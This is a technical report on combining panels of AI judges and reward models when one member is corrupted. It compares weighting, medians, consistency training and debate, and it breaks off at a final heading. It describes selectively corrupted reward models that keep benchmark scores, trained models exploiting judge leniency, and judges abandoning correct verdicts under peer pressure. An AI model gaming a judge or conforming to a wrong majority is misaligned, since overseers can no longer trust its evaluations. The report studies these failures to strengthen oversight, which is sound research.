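# Combining AI judges or reward models when one is corrupted: reliability weighting and forced consensus compared

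## The problem of combining judges when one is corrupted

An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares answers written by a person or another model. A reward model rates how good an answer is with a single number, which developers use to train other models or to pick among their answers. Developers often have several judges or reward models, called a panel, score the same answer. They then need a rule for combining the panel's scores into one.

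Most rules for combining judges work tolerably well when the judges' errors are unrelated. The choice of rule matters more when one judge is corrupted, meaning its errors are systematic and may fall on particular items or favour particular outcomes. Research on combining cameras, depth sensors and other data sources offers two responses. One weights each source by its estimated reliability, and the other forces the sources to agree. A third option, from statistics, is to use the median or a related rule that limits how far any one judge can move the result.

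### Judges, reward models and panels

In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) distinguish between judges that rate an answer on its own, rate it against a reference answer that contains the correct information, or choose the better of two answers. *RightDiff* (2026) sorts the models used as judges into off-the-shelf language models prompted for a verdict, scalar reward models that output only a number, and generative reward models that write out a judgment before stating a preference.

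A scalar reward model starts life as an ordinary language model. Its builders swap the final layer, which would normally predict the next word, for one that outputs a single number. They then train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a human annotator has marked one answer as better. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, give the usual training loss:

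loss = −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) )

Here x is the prompt, y_c the chosen answer, y_r the rejected one, r the model's score, and σ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the chosen answer's score increases relative to the rejected one's. It depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding five points to every score would leave the loss unchanged.

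The finished reward model then guides the training of another model. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model* (2026) summarises reinforcement learning from human feedback as training a model to earn a high expected reward while staying close to its starting point. A mistake in the reward model can therefore affect the behaviour of every model trained with it.

Developers moved to panels because single judges were expensive and biased. In 2024 the usual judge was GPT-4. Verga and colleagues replaced it with three small models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. Each model scored answers independently, and the researchers took a vote on right-or-wrong questions and averaged scores from 1 to 5. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the panel agreed with human graders more than GPT-4 did, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected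 for chance) of 0.763 against 0.627. The panel cost between a seventh and an eighth as much. The gap between its accuracy scores and human graders' also varied less across the evaluated models, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points against 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone.

The result was less one-sided than those figures suggest. Haiku alone slightly beat the panel on another question set, and telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions to 0.725. More importantly for this report, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) observe in *ROPOLL* that the original proposal did not address what happens when a panel member fails badly.

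Later work shows more clearly how much a panel helps. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer the questions in MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, and then had the same five judge all the answers. When one randomly drawn judge did all the scoring, the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice in 51% of repeated trials. Using all five judges, with the same total number of judge calls, cut that to 27%. Small panels get most of the benefit. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), bias fell most on going from one judge to two, and judges beyond the third made little difference. This may be partly because judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that a panel of nine provides only about as much information as two independent votes.

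Averaging two judges can also give a worse result than using the better one alone, even when neither is corrupted. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model with different judges supplying the reward. The model scored 0.296 on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, when trained with one judge, 0.338 with another, and 0.307 with the plain average of the two judges' rewards.

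### Weighting sources and making them agree

Multi-view learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with several descriptions, or views, of the same object. One example is a social-media post with text, pictures and sound (Yang, Zhang and Wang, 2026, *Robust Multi-View Classification under Noisy Supervision via Global Anchor Consensus*). Formally, the data consist of M tables, one per view, and row i of every table describes the same object i, though the columns may have nothing in common (Debaussart-Joniec and Kalogeratos, 2026, *polyview*). A panel of judges fits this pattern if we treat each judge's score as a view of the answer's quality.

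A system that labels rooms has to choose a label even when its views conflict. *Robust Fuzzy Multi-view Learning under View Conflict* (Duan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the photograph and the caption both indicate a bathroom, but the depth map indicates a bedroom.

Reliability-weighted fusion leaves the sources as they are and combines their outputs, with larger weights for those it estimates to be more reliable. For a panel scoring an answer y, the combined score is

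S(y) = w_1 s_1(y) + w_2 s_2(y) + … + w_N s_N(y)

where s_k(y) is judge k's score, w_k its weight, and the weights add up to one. The simplest way to set them appears in *Quality-Aware Robust Multi-View Clustering for Heterogeneous Observation Noise* (2026), where each view's weight is its quality score divided by the sum of all the quality scores. Everything then hangs on where the quality scores come from. Plain averaging avoids the question by assuming that all judges are equally reliable. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, reject that assumption and infer each judge's reliability from the panel's own comparisons, without human labels.

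Forced consensus changes the sources' outputs until they agree. This can happen during training, through a consistency objective that penalises disagreement between the sources, or afterwards, through discussion. The rationale is what *Deep Multi-View Learning for Tire Recommendation* (2022) calls the consensus principle, that reducing the disagreement between views also reduces the error of each. The same paper pairs it with a complementary principle, that each view contains knowledge the others lack. These principles conflict, because making one judge agree with the rest discards anything that only it detected.

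In practice the families overlap. Debaussart-Joniec and Kalogeratos separate alignment, which adjusts each view using the others, from fusion, which merges the views or their predictions, but concede that some methods do a bit of both. The same overlap occurs in panels of judges. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) distinguishes panels that score independently from panels that debate, but its example of a debating panel, ChatEval, ends with a vote or an average and does not require unanimity. The useful test is whether a judge's score can change in response to the other judges' assessments. If it can, some consensus-forming takes place before the scores are aggregated.

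### Four ways a judge can fail

Suppose a sound judge would give an answer a score of q on a scale from 0 to 10. A failing judge gives a different score, and the remedies that could work depend on the pattern of its errors.

Random noise is error that varies unpredictably from call to call and averages to zero. AI judges produce a lot of it. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) ran two judges through 50 trials on 29 questions and attributed 44.7% of the variance in scores to the judges' own randomness. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most self-consistent judge on MT-Bench returned the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. Using more calls and more judges reduces this noise because independent errors cancel.

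Constant bias adds the same amount b to every score, giving q + b. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve judges mark Brazilian school-exam essays out of 1,000. Their average severities differed by up to 219 points, although all twelve correlated with human marks about equally well (between 0.47 and 0.56). Asking the same judge again doesn't remove the bias because, in Sunkavalli's phrase, "replication sharpens a biased number". When two answers are compared using the same judges and weights, b cancels. It matters when a score has to clear a pass mark, or when different judges mark different answers.

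Many tendencies called bias vary from answer to answer. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that judges of computer code are lenient toward code with tidy naming and helpful comments, which raises the scores of some answers and not others. The paper calls this "a consistent direction of error", and a model trained against such a judge can learn to exploit it.

Under constant inversion, the judge gives an answer of quality q a score of 10 − q, so the worst answers get the highest scores. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a bug that had this effect by flipping the sign of the reward during training. The bug also flipped the term that normally keeps the model close to ordinary language, and the two errors together produced fluent text that was as bad as the training could make it. An inverted judge is dangerous, but its scores are still informative.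 Anyone who knows about the inversion can recover the correct scores by subtracting the judge's scores from 10, and a handful of answers of known quality would normally be enough to reveal the inversion.

A selectively corrupted judge behaves correctly on most items and gives wrong verdicts on a chosen few. This can occur without an attacker. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians and then rank all eight answers with the models' names hidden. Every judge favoured its own answers, placing them on average 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did, so the extra error affected one answer in eight.

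An overall record may reveal little even when the corruption is more severe. Puri and Prakash compared a sound reward model with two altered versions of it on 799 pairs of harmful and sensible advice. The original never scored the harmful answer higher, while the altered versions did so in 88% and 98% of pairs. Yet on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, the overall score fell only from 83.8 for the original to 78.5 and 79.0 for the altered versions. A different, unaltered reward model scored 77.9, so someone setting weights by that benchmark would have trusted both corrupted models more than the unaltered one.

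Real failures do not always fit a single category. Acharya and colleagues point out that when a judge's reply is malformed, the software reading it may record a score of zero, an extreme error that nobody intended. Across thirteen judges, this happened in 0.6% of cases on one benchmark and 3.4% on another, and the smallest judge failed on a third of its multilingual items.

### Three judges and two answers

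To compare the rules, suppose judges A, B and C score two answers to the same question, one good and one bad, and C is corrupted. The good answer gets 7 from A, 8 from B and 0 from C. The bad answer gets 4, 3 and 10.

| Rule | Good answer | Bad answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.00 | 5.67 | Bad |
| Median | 7 | 4 | Good |
| Weights 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 6.75 | 4.15 | Good |
| Weights 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 3.75 | 6.75 | Bad |

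The mean fails because it includes a third of any error C makes. If a sound C would have given 7.5 and 3.5, matching the average of A and B, then C's actual scores lower the good answer's mean by 2.5 points and raise the bad answer's by about 2.2. Together, these shifts are enough to close a gap of four points. One wrong score would not have been enough. If C had given the good answer a zero but the bad answer the correct 3.5, the good answer would still have had the higher mean, 5.00 to 3.50.

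The median is the middle score, so it doesn't depend on how extreme C's scores are. Here it is A's score both times. Acharya and colleagues report that a related rule beats averaging when judges fail in biased ways. The median works only if most of the judges are sound. With two judges like C, it would pick the bad answer too.

Which answer wins depends on the weights. Let C have weight w, and let A and B share the rest equally. The good answer then scores 7.5(1 − w) and the bad one 3.5(1 − w) + 10w, so the good answer wins whenever w is below 2/7, or about 0.29. Equal weighting gives C one third, which is slightly too much. A rough estimate of reliability is therefore enough for the good answer to win, provided it rates C somewhat less reliable than A and B. If the estimate wrongly ranks C as the best judge, the panel does worse than it would with equal weights.

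Selective corruption can easily lead to that mistake. Suppose C has picked the better answer in 95 of the last 100 pairs, and A and B in 85 each. Weights proportional to those records give C about 0.36, and the bad answer wins. If C had been inverting every verdict, its record would have made that obvious. The two scores in the example, 0 and 10, are consistent with either failure, so we can't tell from this one pair of answers which occurred.

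The result of forced consensus depends on which judges change their scores. If all three move to the panel average, the good answer gets 5.00 and the bad answer 5.67, so the panel prefers the bad one. If only C moves, to the average of A and B, the good answer gets 7.5 and the bad answer 3.5. In both cases the final scores no longer show that the judges disagreed, which matters if disagreement was the only sign that something was wrong.

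Whether weighting, consensus or a median picks the better answer thus depends on the kind of failure and on what information the rule has about the judges. A rule may have only the scores for the answers at hand, or it may also have each judge's stated confidence or its verdicts on thousands of earlier items. It may also have an anchor, which is a quality signal from outside the panel, such as a test run, a human label or a known answer. A comparison is fair only if the rules had the same information.

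## Training sources to agree

A consistency objective penalises sources for disagreeing and requires no labels. A developer with three judges and a million ungraded answers can measure how much the judges disagree on each answer and train them to disagree less. This makes the judges more accurate only if certain assumptions about their errors hold, and a corrupted judge violates the most important one.

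### Why agreement can be informative

The idea goes back to co-training, a method for learning to classify items when few of them have labels. Suppose that either the picture or the sound of a video clip is enough to tell whether it features a dog or a cat. A developer uses a few labelled clips to train one classifier on the pictures and another on the sound. Each classifier then labels the clips it is confident about, and the other learns from those labels. Co-regularisation pursues the same goal with a single loss:

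loss = E_A + E_B + λ × average of (f_A(x) − f_B(x))²

E_A and E_B are the two classifiers' errors on the labelled clips, f_A(x) and f_B(x) are their outputs for an unlabelled clip x, and λ sets the strength of the penalty for disagreement. The few labelled clips are necessary because without them, two classifiers that gave every clip the same score would have zero loss.

According to *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013), the original analysis of co-training assumes that either view alone determines the correct label and that the views are independent once we know that label. A mistake by one classifier is then no evidence of whether the other is also mistaken.

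Suppose two classifiers are each right 80% of the time and err independently. Both are right on 64% of clips and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. When they agree, they are right 94% of the time (0.64/0.68), so their agreement is worth learning from. If they always made the same mistakes, they would agree on every clip but still be right only 80% of the time.

Under the independence assumption, a mediocre classifier on one view can train a good one on the other. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* treats the first classifier's outputs as labels with some errors. Within each class, their error rate does not depend on anything the second classifier can observe, so it cannot learn a false pattern from the errors. With enough unlabelled data, the second classifier's error rate approaches the lowest achievable. The first classifier only has to be weakly informative, and a small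 labelled sample can ensure that.

These conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary. *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* (2017) states that all earlier analyses had studied only sufficient conditions for co-training to work. A panel whose errors are somewhat related might therefore still benefit.

However, AI judges are far from independent. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) attributes their shared failures to overlapping training data, common architectures and reused prompt templates. It adds that these links don't divide judges into clear-cut families, so a developer can't get independent judges just by picking one from each family.

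Selective corruption causes a different problem, which a judge's overall accuracy doesn't show. Suppose judge C gives the wrong verdict on 5% of items. If those items are a random sample, another judge learning from C will receive mostly correct verdicts on every kind of item, and the errors will average out. If they are all the items on one topic, the other judge will receive only wrong verdicts on that topic and will learn to repeat them.

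### What the penalty does to three judges

The simplest consistency objective acts directly on the scores. Let s_j be the score that judge j originally gives an answer and t_j its adjusted score. With J judges, we choose the adjusted scores to minimise

Σ_j (t_j − s_j)² + λ Σ_{j<k} (t_j − t_k)²

The first sum keeps each judge close to its original score, and the second penalises every pair of judges for differing. Setting the derivative with respect to t_j to zero gives

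(t_j − s_j) + λJ (t_j − t̄) = 0

where t̄ is the mean of the adjusted scores. If we add up these equations for all the judges, the second terms cancel, so the adjusted scores must have the same mean as the original ones. Calling that mean m, we get

t_j = m + (s_j − m) / (1 + λJ)

Each judge therefore reports the panel's mean plus a fraction of its own deviation from that mean. In the earlier example, A, B and C scored the good answer 7, 8 and 0, and the bad answer 4, 3 and 10. The table gives each judge's adjusted scores, with the good answer's first.

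| λ | A | B | C | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.00, 4.00 | 8.00, 3.00 | 0.00, 10.00 | Good, 2 to 1 |
| 1 | 5.50, 5.25 | 5.75, 5.00 | 3.75, 6.75 | Good, 2 to 1 |
| 2 | 5.29, 5.43 | 5.43, 5.29 | 4.29, 6.29 | Bad, 2 to 1 |
| 3 | 5.20, 5.50 | 5.30, 5.40 | 4.50, 6.10 | Bad, 3 to 0 |

Judge A originally prefers the good answer by 3 points and B by 5, but C prefers the bad one by 10, so the mean favours the bad answer by two-thirds of a point. As λ grows, all three judges' preferences move toward the mean. A switches to the bad answer above λ = 1.5 and B above λ = 2.5, so all three judges end up preferring the bad answer even though two of them originally preferred the good one.

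The penalty never changes the average, so it can't help a panel that averages its scores, but it can hurt one that votes or takes the median. The median is still A's score, so a panel that uses it also picks the bad answer once λ exceeds 1.5. A developer who plans to use voting or the median should apply it to the original scores.

The penalty spreads C's error across all the judges. A fraction λ/(1 + λJ) of the error is added to each of the other judges' scores. At λ = 1, a quarter goes to A, a quarter goes to B, and half remains in C's score. The error added to A's and B's scores has no limit, because it grows in proportion to C's error.

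Sharing errors among the judges is useful when those errors are random and independent. If each judge's error has variance σ², the penalty at λ = 1 cuts that variance to 0.375σ², close to the σ²/3 from averaging three judges. This would suit a developer who wants to train three judges together and then run only one. But the penalty also hides corruption. At λ = 3, it shrinks the 8-point gap between B and C on the good answer to 0.8, which could easily pass for ordinary noise.

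These results depend partly on using squared distances. If the first sum used absolute distances, and the penalty were strong enough to force complete agreement, the judges' scores would converge to the median of their original scores, and in this example all the judges would prefer the good answer. The calculation also assumes that every score can be adjusted freely. Real training changes a model's parameters, so training a judge on one answer also affects how it scores others, which can help or hurt.

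### When the worst view dominates training

Experiments on multi-view data suggest that the effect on parameters can be severe. In *Investigating and Mitigating the Side Effects of Noisy Views*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2023) studied clustering, which sorts unlabelled items into groups. In many clustering methods, all views share some network parameters, and training pushes each view's group assignments toward a common target. The loss is the squared distance between each view's assignments and that target, summed over all views.

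A noisy view has no clear groups, so it stays far from the target whatever the parameters are. It therefore accounts for most of the loss, and training keeps adjusting the shared parameters to fit it, which worsens the fit for views that already fit well. Xu and colleagues call this the noisy-view drawback. The three judges show the same imbalance. If the common target for the good answer is the mean of 5, the squared distances are 4 for A, 9 for B and 25 for C, so C accounts for about two-thirds of the loss.

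The paper also derives an upper limit on accuracy, which in simplified notation is

accuracy ≤ 1 − (D − L) / 2N

N is the number of items, D is the squared distance between the noisiest view's assignments and the correct ones, and L is that view's squared distance from the common target. If training makes the noisiest view match the target, L falls to zero and the target can be no more accurate than that view.

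To see how often this matters, the researchers compared nine earlier multi-view methods with a single-view method that used only the best view. On four real-world datasets, the multi-view methods were less accurate in 26 of 35 comparisons, even though several already weighted the views. On the Caltech image collection, the single-view method reached 88.2% accuracy, higher than eight of the nine multi-view methods. However, the single-view method has an unrealistic advantage, because identifying the best view requires knowing the correct groups.

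Xu and colleagues then took four easier datasets and gave each an extra view made of random noise. Some of the methods they tested use contrastive learning, which pulls together the representations of the same item in different views and pushes apart those of different items. One of these, CPSPAN, fell from 84.8% to 11.8% on a dataset of ten handwritten digits, about what guessing would achieve. Another, DSIMVC, fell only from 99.0% to 90.4%, so a useless view evidently does not ruin the results of every method that aligns views.

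The researchers' own method, MVCAN, gives each view separate parameters and lets each view's target differ from the common one by a relabelling of the groups. They tested MVCAN without each of these features on the digits and on BDGP, a dataset describing fruit-fly embryos. The figures are percentages of items in the correct group.

| Version | BDGP | BDGP with noise view | Digits | Digits with noise view |
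|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 98.4 | 98.0 | 99.5 | 99.0 |
| One common target | 97.3 | 97.7 | 98.6 | 90.2 |
| Shared parameters | 66.0 | 60.2 | 84.0 | 61.1 |

Sharing parameters caused most of the drop in performance. Imposing a common target lowered performance by 8.8 points on the digits with the noise view, but barely lowered it on BDGP. Noise can't fully explain the drop, because sharing parameters lowered performance on BDGP by 32 points even without the noise view. However, one of BDGP's original views is poor, reaching only 45.7% by itself, compared with 92.6% for the best view.

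This suggests that the danger of training a panel of judges to agree depends on how the judges are built. Reward models that are separate output layers on one network share most of their parameters. Judges from different companies share none, so training them to agree would expose them mainly to the harm of having a common target. That harm could be greater for judges than for clusters. Groups can be relabelled harmlessly because their names are arbitrary, but a score of 9 out of 10 has a fixed meaning, so judges can't differ in the same way.

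In *Reliable Representation Learning for Incomplete Multi-View Missing Multi-Label Classification*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of alignment more directly. Their network labels images using six kinds of visual features, such as colour and texture. To make the task realistic, they removed half of the feature sets and half of the training labels. Their alignment loss is the squared distance between an image's normalised representations from each pair of feature sets.

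They tested this loss alone and with two others. The reconstruction loss requires each view's representation to keep enough information to recover the original features. The label-structure loss requires images with similar human labels to have similar representations within each view. The table gives average precision, which measures how highly the network ranks the correct labels, before and after adding alignment.

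| Other losses in use | Corel5k | ESPGame | IAPRTC12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.381 → 0.368 | 0.286 → 0.278 | 0.309 → 0.299 |
| Reconstruction | 0.387 → 0.391 | 0.292 → 0.295 | 0.314 → 0.323 |
| Label structure | 0.389 → 0.410 | 0.285 → 0.301 | 0.313 → 0.334 |
| Both | 0.403 → 0.427 | 0.291 → 0.314 | 0.321 → 0.346 |

Alignment alone made the results worse on all three image collections. The researchers suggest that aligning views without regard to their quality may pull better views toward poorer ones. The declines are small but also appear in the paper's other ranking measures.

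Alignment helped most when combined with the label-structure loss. The basic network already learns from human labels, but only through the combined representation of all six views. The label-structure loss ties each view to the labels separately, which gives some protection against alignment pulling a view away from them. For judges, the equivalent would be to check each judge, not just the panel's combined score, against an anchor while training them to agree.

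Liu and colleagues also phase in the alignment loss, multiplying it by 1 − β^t, where t counts passes through the training data. With β = 0.97, the value they recommend for these three collections, the weight starts at zero and reaches one half after about 23 passes. They reason that representations are still noisy early in training, so aligning them rigidly then is useless or harmful.

### Where consistency helps

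Consistency objectives have worked better when applied to something other than the sources' verdicts. *Trusted Multi-view Learning with Label Noise* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses one to handle mislabelled training data. For each view, the method estimates a table of probabilities that an item of one class was given the label of another, such as a dog labelled as a wolf. The consistency loss sums the absolute differences between each view's table and the average table.

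Agreement makes sense here because the annotators produced only one set of labels, so the same mistakes affect every view. The views' predictions can still differ on whether a particular animal is a dog. With half the training labels wrong, the method classified 88.9% of handwritten numerals correctly, against 86.2% for the next-best method, and it led by about four to five percentage points on the other four datasets. With correct labels, it came first on only one of the five. These tests compare complete methods, so they don't show how much the consistency loss contributed.

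Training can also enforce consistency between altered copies of the same data. In *Robust Multi-View Learning via Representation Fusion of Sample-Level Attention*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) make two damaged copies of each item. They add random noise to some views in one copy and delete some views from the other. A single network combines the views in each copy into one representation, and contrastive training makes the two representations more similar. They avoid aligning individual views with each other because they expect poor views to degrade good ones.

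With half of the training labels wrong, the method reached 93.6% accuracy on BDGP, compared with 43.7% for the same kind of network trained on the labels alone. It also improved accuracy on the other four datasets. A version that weighted views but used no damaged copies reached 69.8% on BDGP, so the copies added about 24 points there. They added 26 points on a collection of YouTube videos but only two on each of two other datasets. On one of those two, a version with neither weighting nor damaged copies scored 75.3%, higher than the full method's 73.5%.

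A comparable objective for an AI judge would require it to give the same score to an answer and to a copy that differs only in a detail such as formatting. This might make the judge less sensitive to irrelevant details. It wouldn't correct a judge that consistently favours wrong answers, because that judge would give both copies the same wrong score. Unlike a penalty for disagreement between judges, it wouldn't spread the error to other judges.

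*RAC-DMVC* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines consistency with reliability weighting. Noise can make unrelated items look alike, so contrastive learning can pull the wrong pairs together. To limit this, the method gives each pair a weight that shrinks as the distance between the two representations grows. But it fixes the similarity of an item's two views at the maximum, however different they look. The weights therefore guard against matching the wrong items, but they don't stop a view that is wrong about an item from pulling on the others, which is the main concern for a panel with a corrupted judge.

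### Reward models trained on one another's judgments

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a panel of judges or reward models to agree, or to match its own majority vote, while one member was corrupted. Several studies have trained some models on the judgments of others, and their results suggest how corruption might spread.

In *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), two reward models train together on pairs of answers that people have ranked, sometimes wrongly. Each model selects the pairs that seem trustworthy, broadly those on which its loss is low and stable, and the other model reviews the selection. This is meant to avoid confirmation bias, since a model that chose its own training data would tend to keep whatever it had already learned. The method also introduces the data in a planned order, which keeps the two models at a similar level of ability so that neither is too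 weak to review the other.

This is milder than a consistency penalty because disagreement affects only which pairs the models learn from, and neither model has to change its score to match the other's. A corrupted partner could still do harm by passing bad pairs and rejecting good ones. With only two models, there would be no majority to help identify which was at fault.

In *Improving Large Vision and Language Models* (2025), models that answer questions about images score one another's answers. Each scorer gives 1 to 5 points for each of helpfulness, correctness, verbosity, coherence and complexity, and the method divides the total by 25. The average across scorers becomes the training reward. Scores range from 0.2 to 1, so one corrupted scorer out of three could shift an answer's reward by at most 0.27. Because the same models answer and judge, training them on a distorted reward could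 also affect their later scoring, even though the loss has no term that rewards agreement.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) directly measures how much agreement between reward models helps. Its developers used a pair of reward models to check a large pool of preference data, keeping some labels and reversing others. When people reviewed a sample, they agreed with the models' decisions on 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversed ones. The developers then ran the same test with two strong existing reward models. One of these alone matched human judgment on 69% of the kept pairs and 57% of the reversed ones, and combining it with the other raised those figures only to 71% and 60%. The two or three points gained by adding a second model were far fewer than the further 15 to 32 gained by using better models.

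## Judges that see one another's verdicts

Discussion can also bring judges into agreement. In a procedure called multi-agent debate, each judge first assesses an answer alone, then reads the other judges' verdicts and reasons and votes again. After one or more rounds, the majority decides. Unlike training with a consistency objective, debate leaves the models unchanged, and any pressure to agree comes from what the judges read. Researchers have mostly studied debate as a way of answering questions, but it works the same way when models judge someone else's answer.

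### Seven judges and 600 programs

Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, measured how discussion affects disagreement among AI judges. Seven judges, each from a different company, decided whether each of 600 short programs written by other models was correct. Shu determined the correct verdicts by running each program against a full set of tests. The judges first voted without seeing one another's verdicts. In each of three later rounds, every judge saw its six peers' latest verdicts, in random order and without names, with up to 400 characters of reasoning from each.

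If any judge's reply about a program contained no readable verdict, Shu dropped that program from then on. The table covers the 291 programs that remained through every round.

| Round | Unanimous votes | Verdicts changed since last round | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 39.5% | – | 91.8% |
| 1 | 95.2% | 11.8% | 92.4% |
| 2 | 98.6% | 0.7% | 92.4% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 0.1% | 92.4% |

The panel became far more unanimous, and almost all of that increase came in the first round. It judged two more programs correctly, which could easily be chance.

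The programs that dropped out were harder for the judges than those that remained. Of those lost in round 1, 31.1% had split the judges 4–3 in the blind vote, compared with 3.7% of those that remained. The blind majority had also been right less often on the lost programs (70.8% against 92.0%). One judge was involved in 256 of the 277 losses, but without that judge unanimity still rose from 55.4% to 95.3% in one round. The larger problem is that the results describe mostly easy programs, so we don't know what discussion does to the most contested ones. Discussion also increased agreement on 141 mathematics problems, where one round raised unanimity from 73.8% to 97.2%.

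### Why the judges converged

When judges changed their verdicts in round 1, they moved toward the majority of their peers 96.3% of the time. This could be conformity, but they might also have moved the same way without seeing anyone else's verdict, so Shu reran the round from the same blind votes under three other conditions. In these, the judges took a second careful look with no information about their peers, saw their peers' real verdicts without the reasons, or saw random verdicts with stock justifications. The table covers the 280 programs with readable verdicts in every condition.

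| What the judges saw | Unanimous votes |
|---|---|
| Blind vote | 43.2% |
| Second look, no peers | 83.6% |
| Random verdicts, stock reasons | 78.2% |
| Peers' real verdicts, no reasons | 89.6% |
| Peers' real verdicts and reasons | 93.9% |

Asking judges to reconsider produced about four-fifths of the rise in agreement on its own, so a developer who does only that will also lose most of the judges' disagreement. Showing judges one another's real verdicts added six points, and including the reasons added another four.

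The random verdicts still influenced the judges, with 89.5% of changes going toward the majority they were shown. That figure probably overstates conformity, because 82% of the random verdicts were verdicts of "correct", to match the real ones, and most of the programs were in fact correct. But some judges clearly deferred to the vote count. One that had found a real bug dropped its objection because "the majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation".

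Peers had a larger effect in *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026). Three copies of a model either discussed questions or reconsidered them alone for the same number of rounds. On questions where the copies initially disagreed, 94–99% of groups were unanimous after twelve rounds of discussion, compared with about 36% of groups whose members worked alone. Shu's judges may have converged more readily on a second look because they had only two verdicts to choose from.

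Models conform less on matters of opinion. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), models debated 50 political and social questions with no correct answer, and their final choice matched their first in 92–97% of comparisons. The agreement they expressed was a poor guide to whether they changed their choice. When instructed to be friendly, they reported strong agreement with the previous speaker in 71–96% of replies, compared with 10–19% when instructed to be hostile. A panel that judges style might therefore keep more of its disagreement than one that checks code.

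### What the panel loses

Disagreement among judges can show a developer which verdicts to check. In the blind vote on all 600 programs, the majority was right on 65.3% of the 98 programs that split the judges 4–3 and on 85.5% of the rest. Discussion among the judges removed this warning. Among the 291 programs that lasted three rounds of discussion, the blind majority was wrong on 24, and at least one judge dissented on 16 of those. After the three rounds, the majority was wrong on 22, and all 22 votes were unanimous.

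A close split between the judges was a useful sign that the majority might be wrong, but a single dissent was not much of one. At least one judge dissented on 176 of the 291 programs, and the majority was wrong on 9% of those, compared with 7% of the programs with a unanimous vote.

Shu also tested whether outside evidence could correct the panel, by replacing one judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of each program's tests. Replacing one of seven votes can reverse the verdict only when the split is 4–3. The blind vote produced ten such splits. The test result matched the majority on eight and correctly contradicted it on the other two. For each of those two, replacing any of the four majority judges reversed the verdict, which makes eight corrections out of 2,037 possible replacements (291 programs times seven judges). After one round of discussion, only two 4–3 splits remained,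 and the test result matched the majority on both. After two rounds there were none, so replacing one vote could no longer change any verdict.

Discussion therefore removed a benefit of only two programs, and that benefit was specific to giving the tests a single vote. A rule that lets the tests overrule the whole panel can still change verdicts after discussion, but there are no longer close splits to identify the verdicts it should change. When Shu tried this rule on the votes after discussion, two of the three reversals were wrong. Before discussion, a version limited to close splits made only correct reversals. Shu also cites *Minority Sentinel* (2026), in which a language model read entire debates and decided whether to overturn the majority, and only 42.7% of its reversals were right.

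### A corrupted judge in the discussion

Shu did not plant a corrupted judge, so the experiment doesn't show whether one would change the others' verdicts. In the earlier example, A and B prefer the good answer and C prefers the bad one. If judges switch only when most of their peers disagree with them, C switches, but A and B don't, because each has one peer who agrees and one who disagrees. The panel then unanimously picks the good answer, which is a better result than averaging the scores would give. But the final vote no longer gives any hint that C is corrupted. If C instead keeps its verdict and persuades either A or B, the bad answer wins 2 to 1.

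Some judges change their verdicts much more often than others. In Shu's first round, the share of verdicts changed ranged from 0.7% to 26.1% across judges. A corrupted judge that never changed its verdicts would have an advantage over judges that often change theirs.

A simple model from *Debate or Vote* (2025) shows how that advantage could build up. Suppose each of N judges starts with the same tally of m imaginary votes, a fraction p of them for the right answer. Each judge votes for the right answer with probability p, and then everyone adds all N votes to their tally. On average Np of the new votes are right, so the expected new fraction is

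(mp + Np) / (m + N) = p

Under these conditions, discussion neither helps nor hurts on average. The same paper's measurements only partly fit this. Over five rounds, the average accuracy of copies of one model stayed at 80.2% on medical questions, rose from 82.3% to 83.4% on common-sense questions, and fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic.

Now let one judge always vote for the wrong answer. The expected number of right votes drops to (N − 1)p, and the expected new fraction becomes

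p × (m + N − 1) / (m + N)

This is always less than p. With three judges and m = 3 at the start, two sound judges that each begin with an 80% chance of being right fall to 67% after one round, 59% after two and 54% after three. The calculation assumes that the sound judges give every vote equal weight and never learn to discount the corrupted judge. Real judges might do better, or they might do worse if the corrupted judge argues well.

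Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* that three models were more likely to accept a peer's wrong answer when the peer gave a plausible but false explanation for it. They gave each model a correct answer as its own earlier view, then showed it one peer with a wrong answer. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64.4% of the time when the peer only stated it and 87.0% when the peer explained it. The rate rose from 20.0% to 37.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23.4% to 54.4% for Qwen3-Plus. The researchers had picked questions on which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead, so these rates would be too high for ordinary discussions.

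Batra and colleagues found that all three of their models gave a peer's message more weight when the prompt described the peer as having a strong record on similar questions. A selectively corrupted judge could have such a record, so telling the panel how accurate each judge has been could increase the corrupted judge's influence.

### When discussion helps

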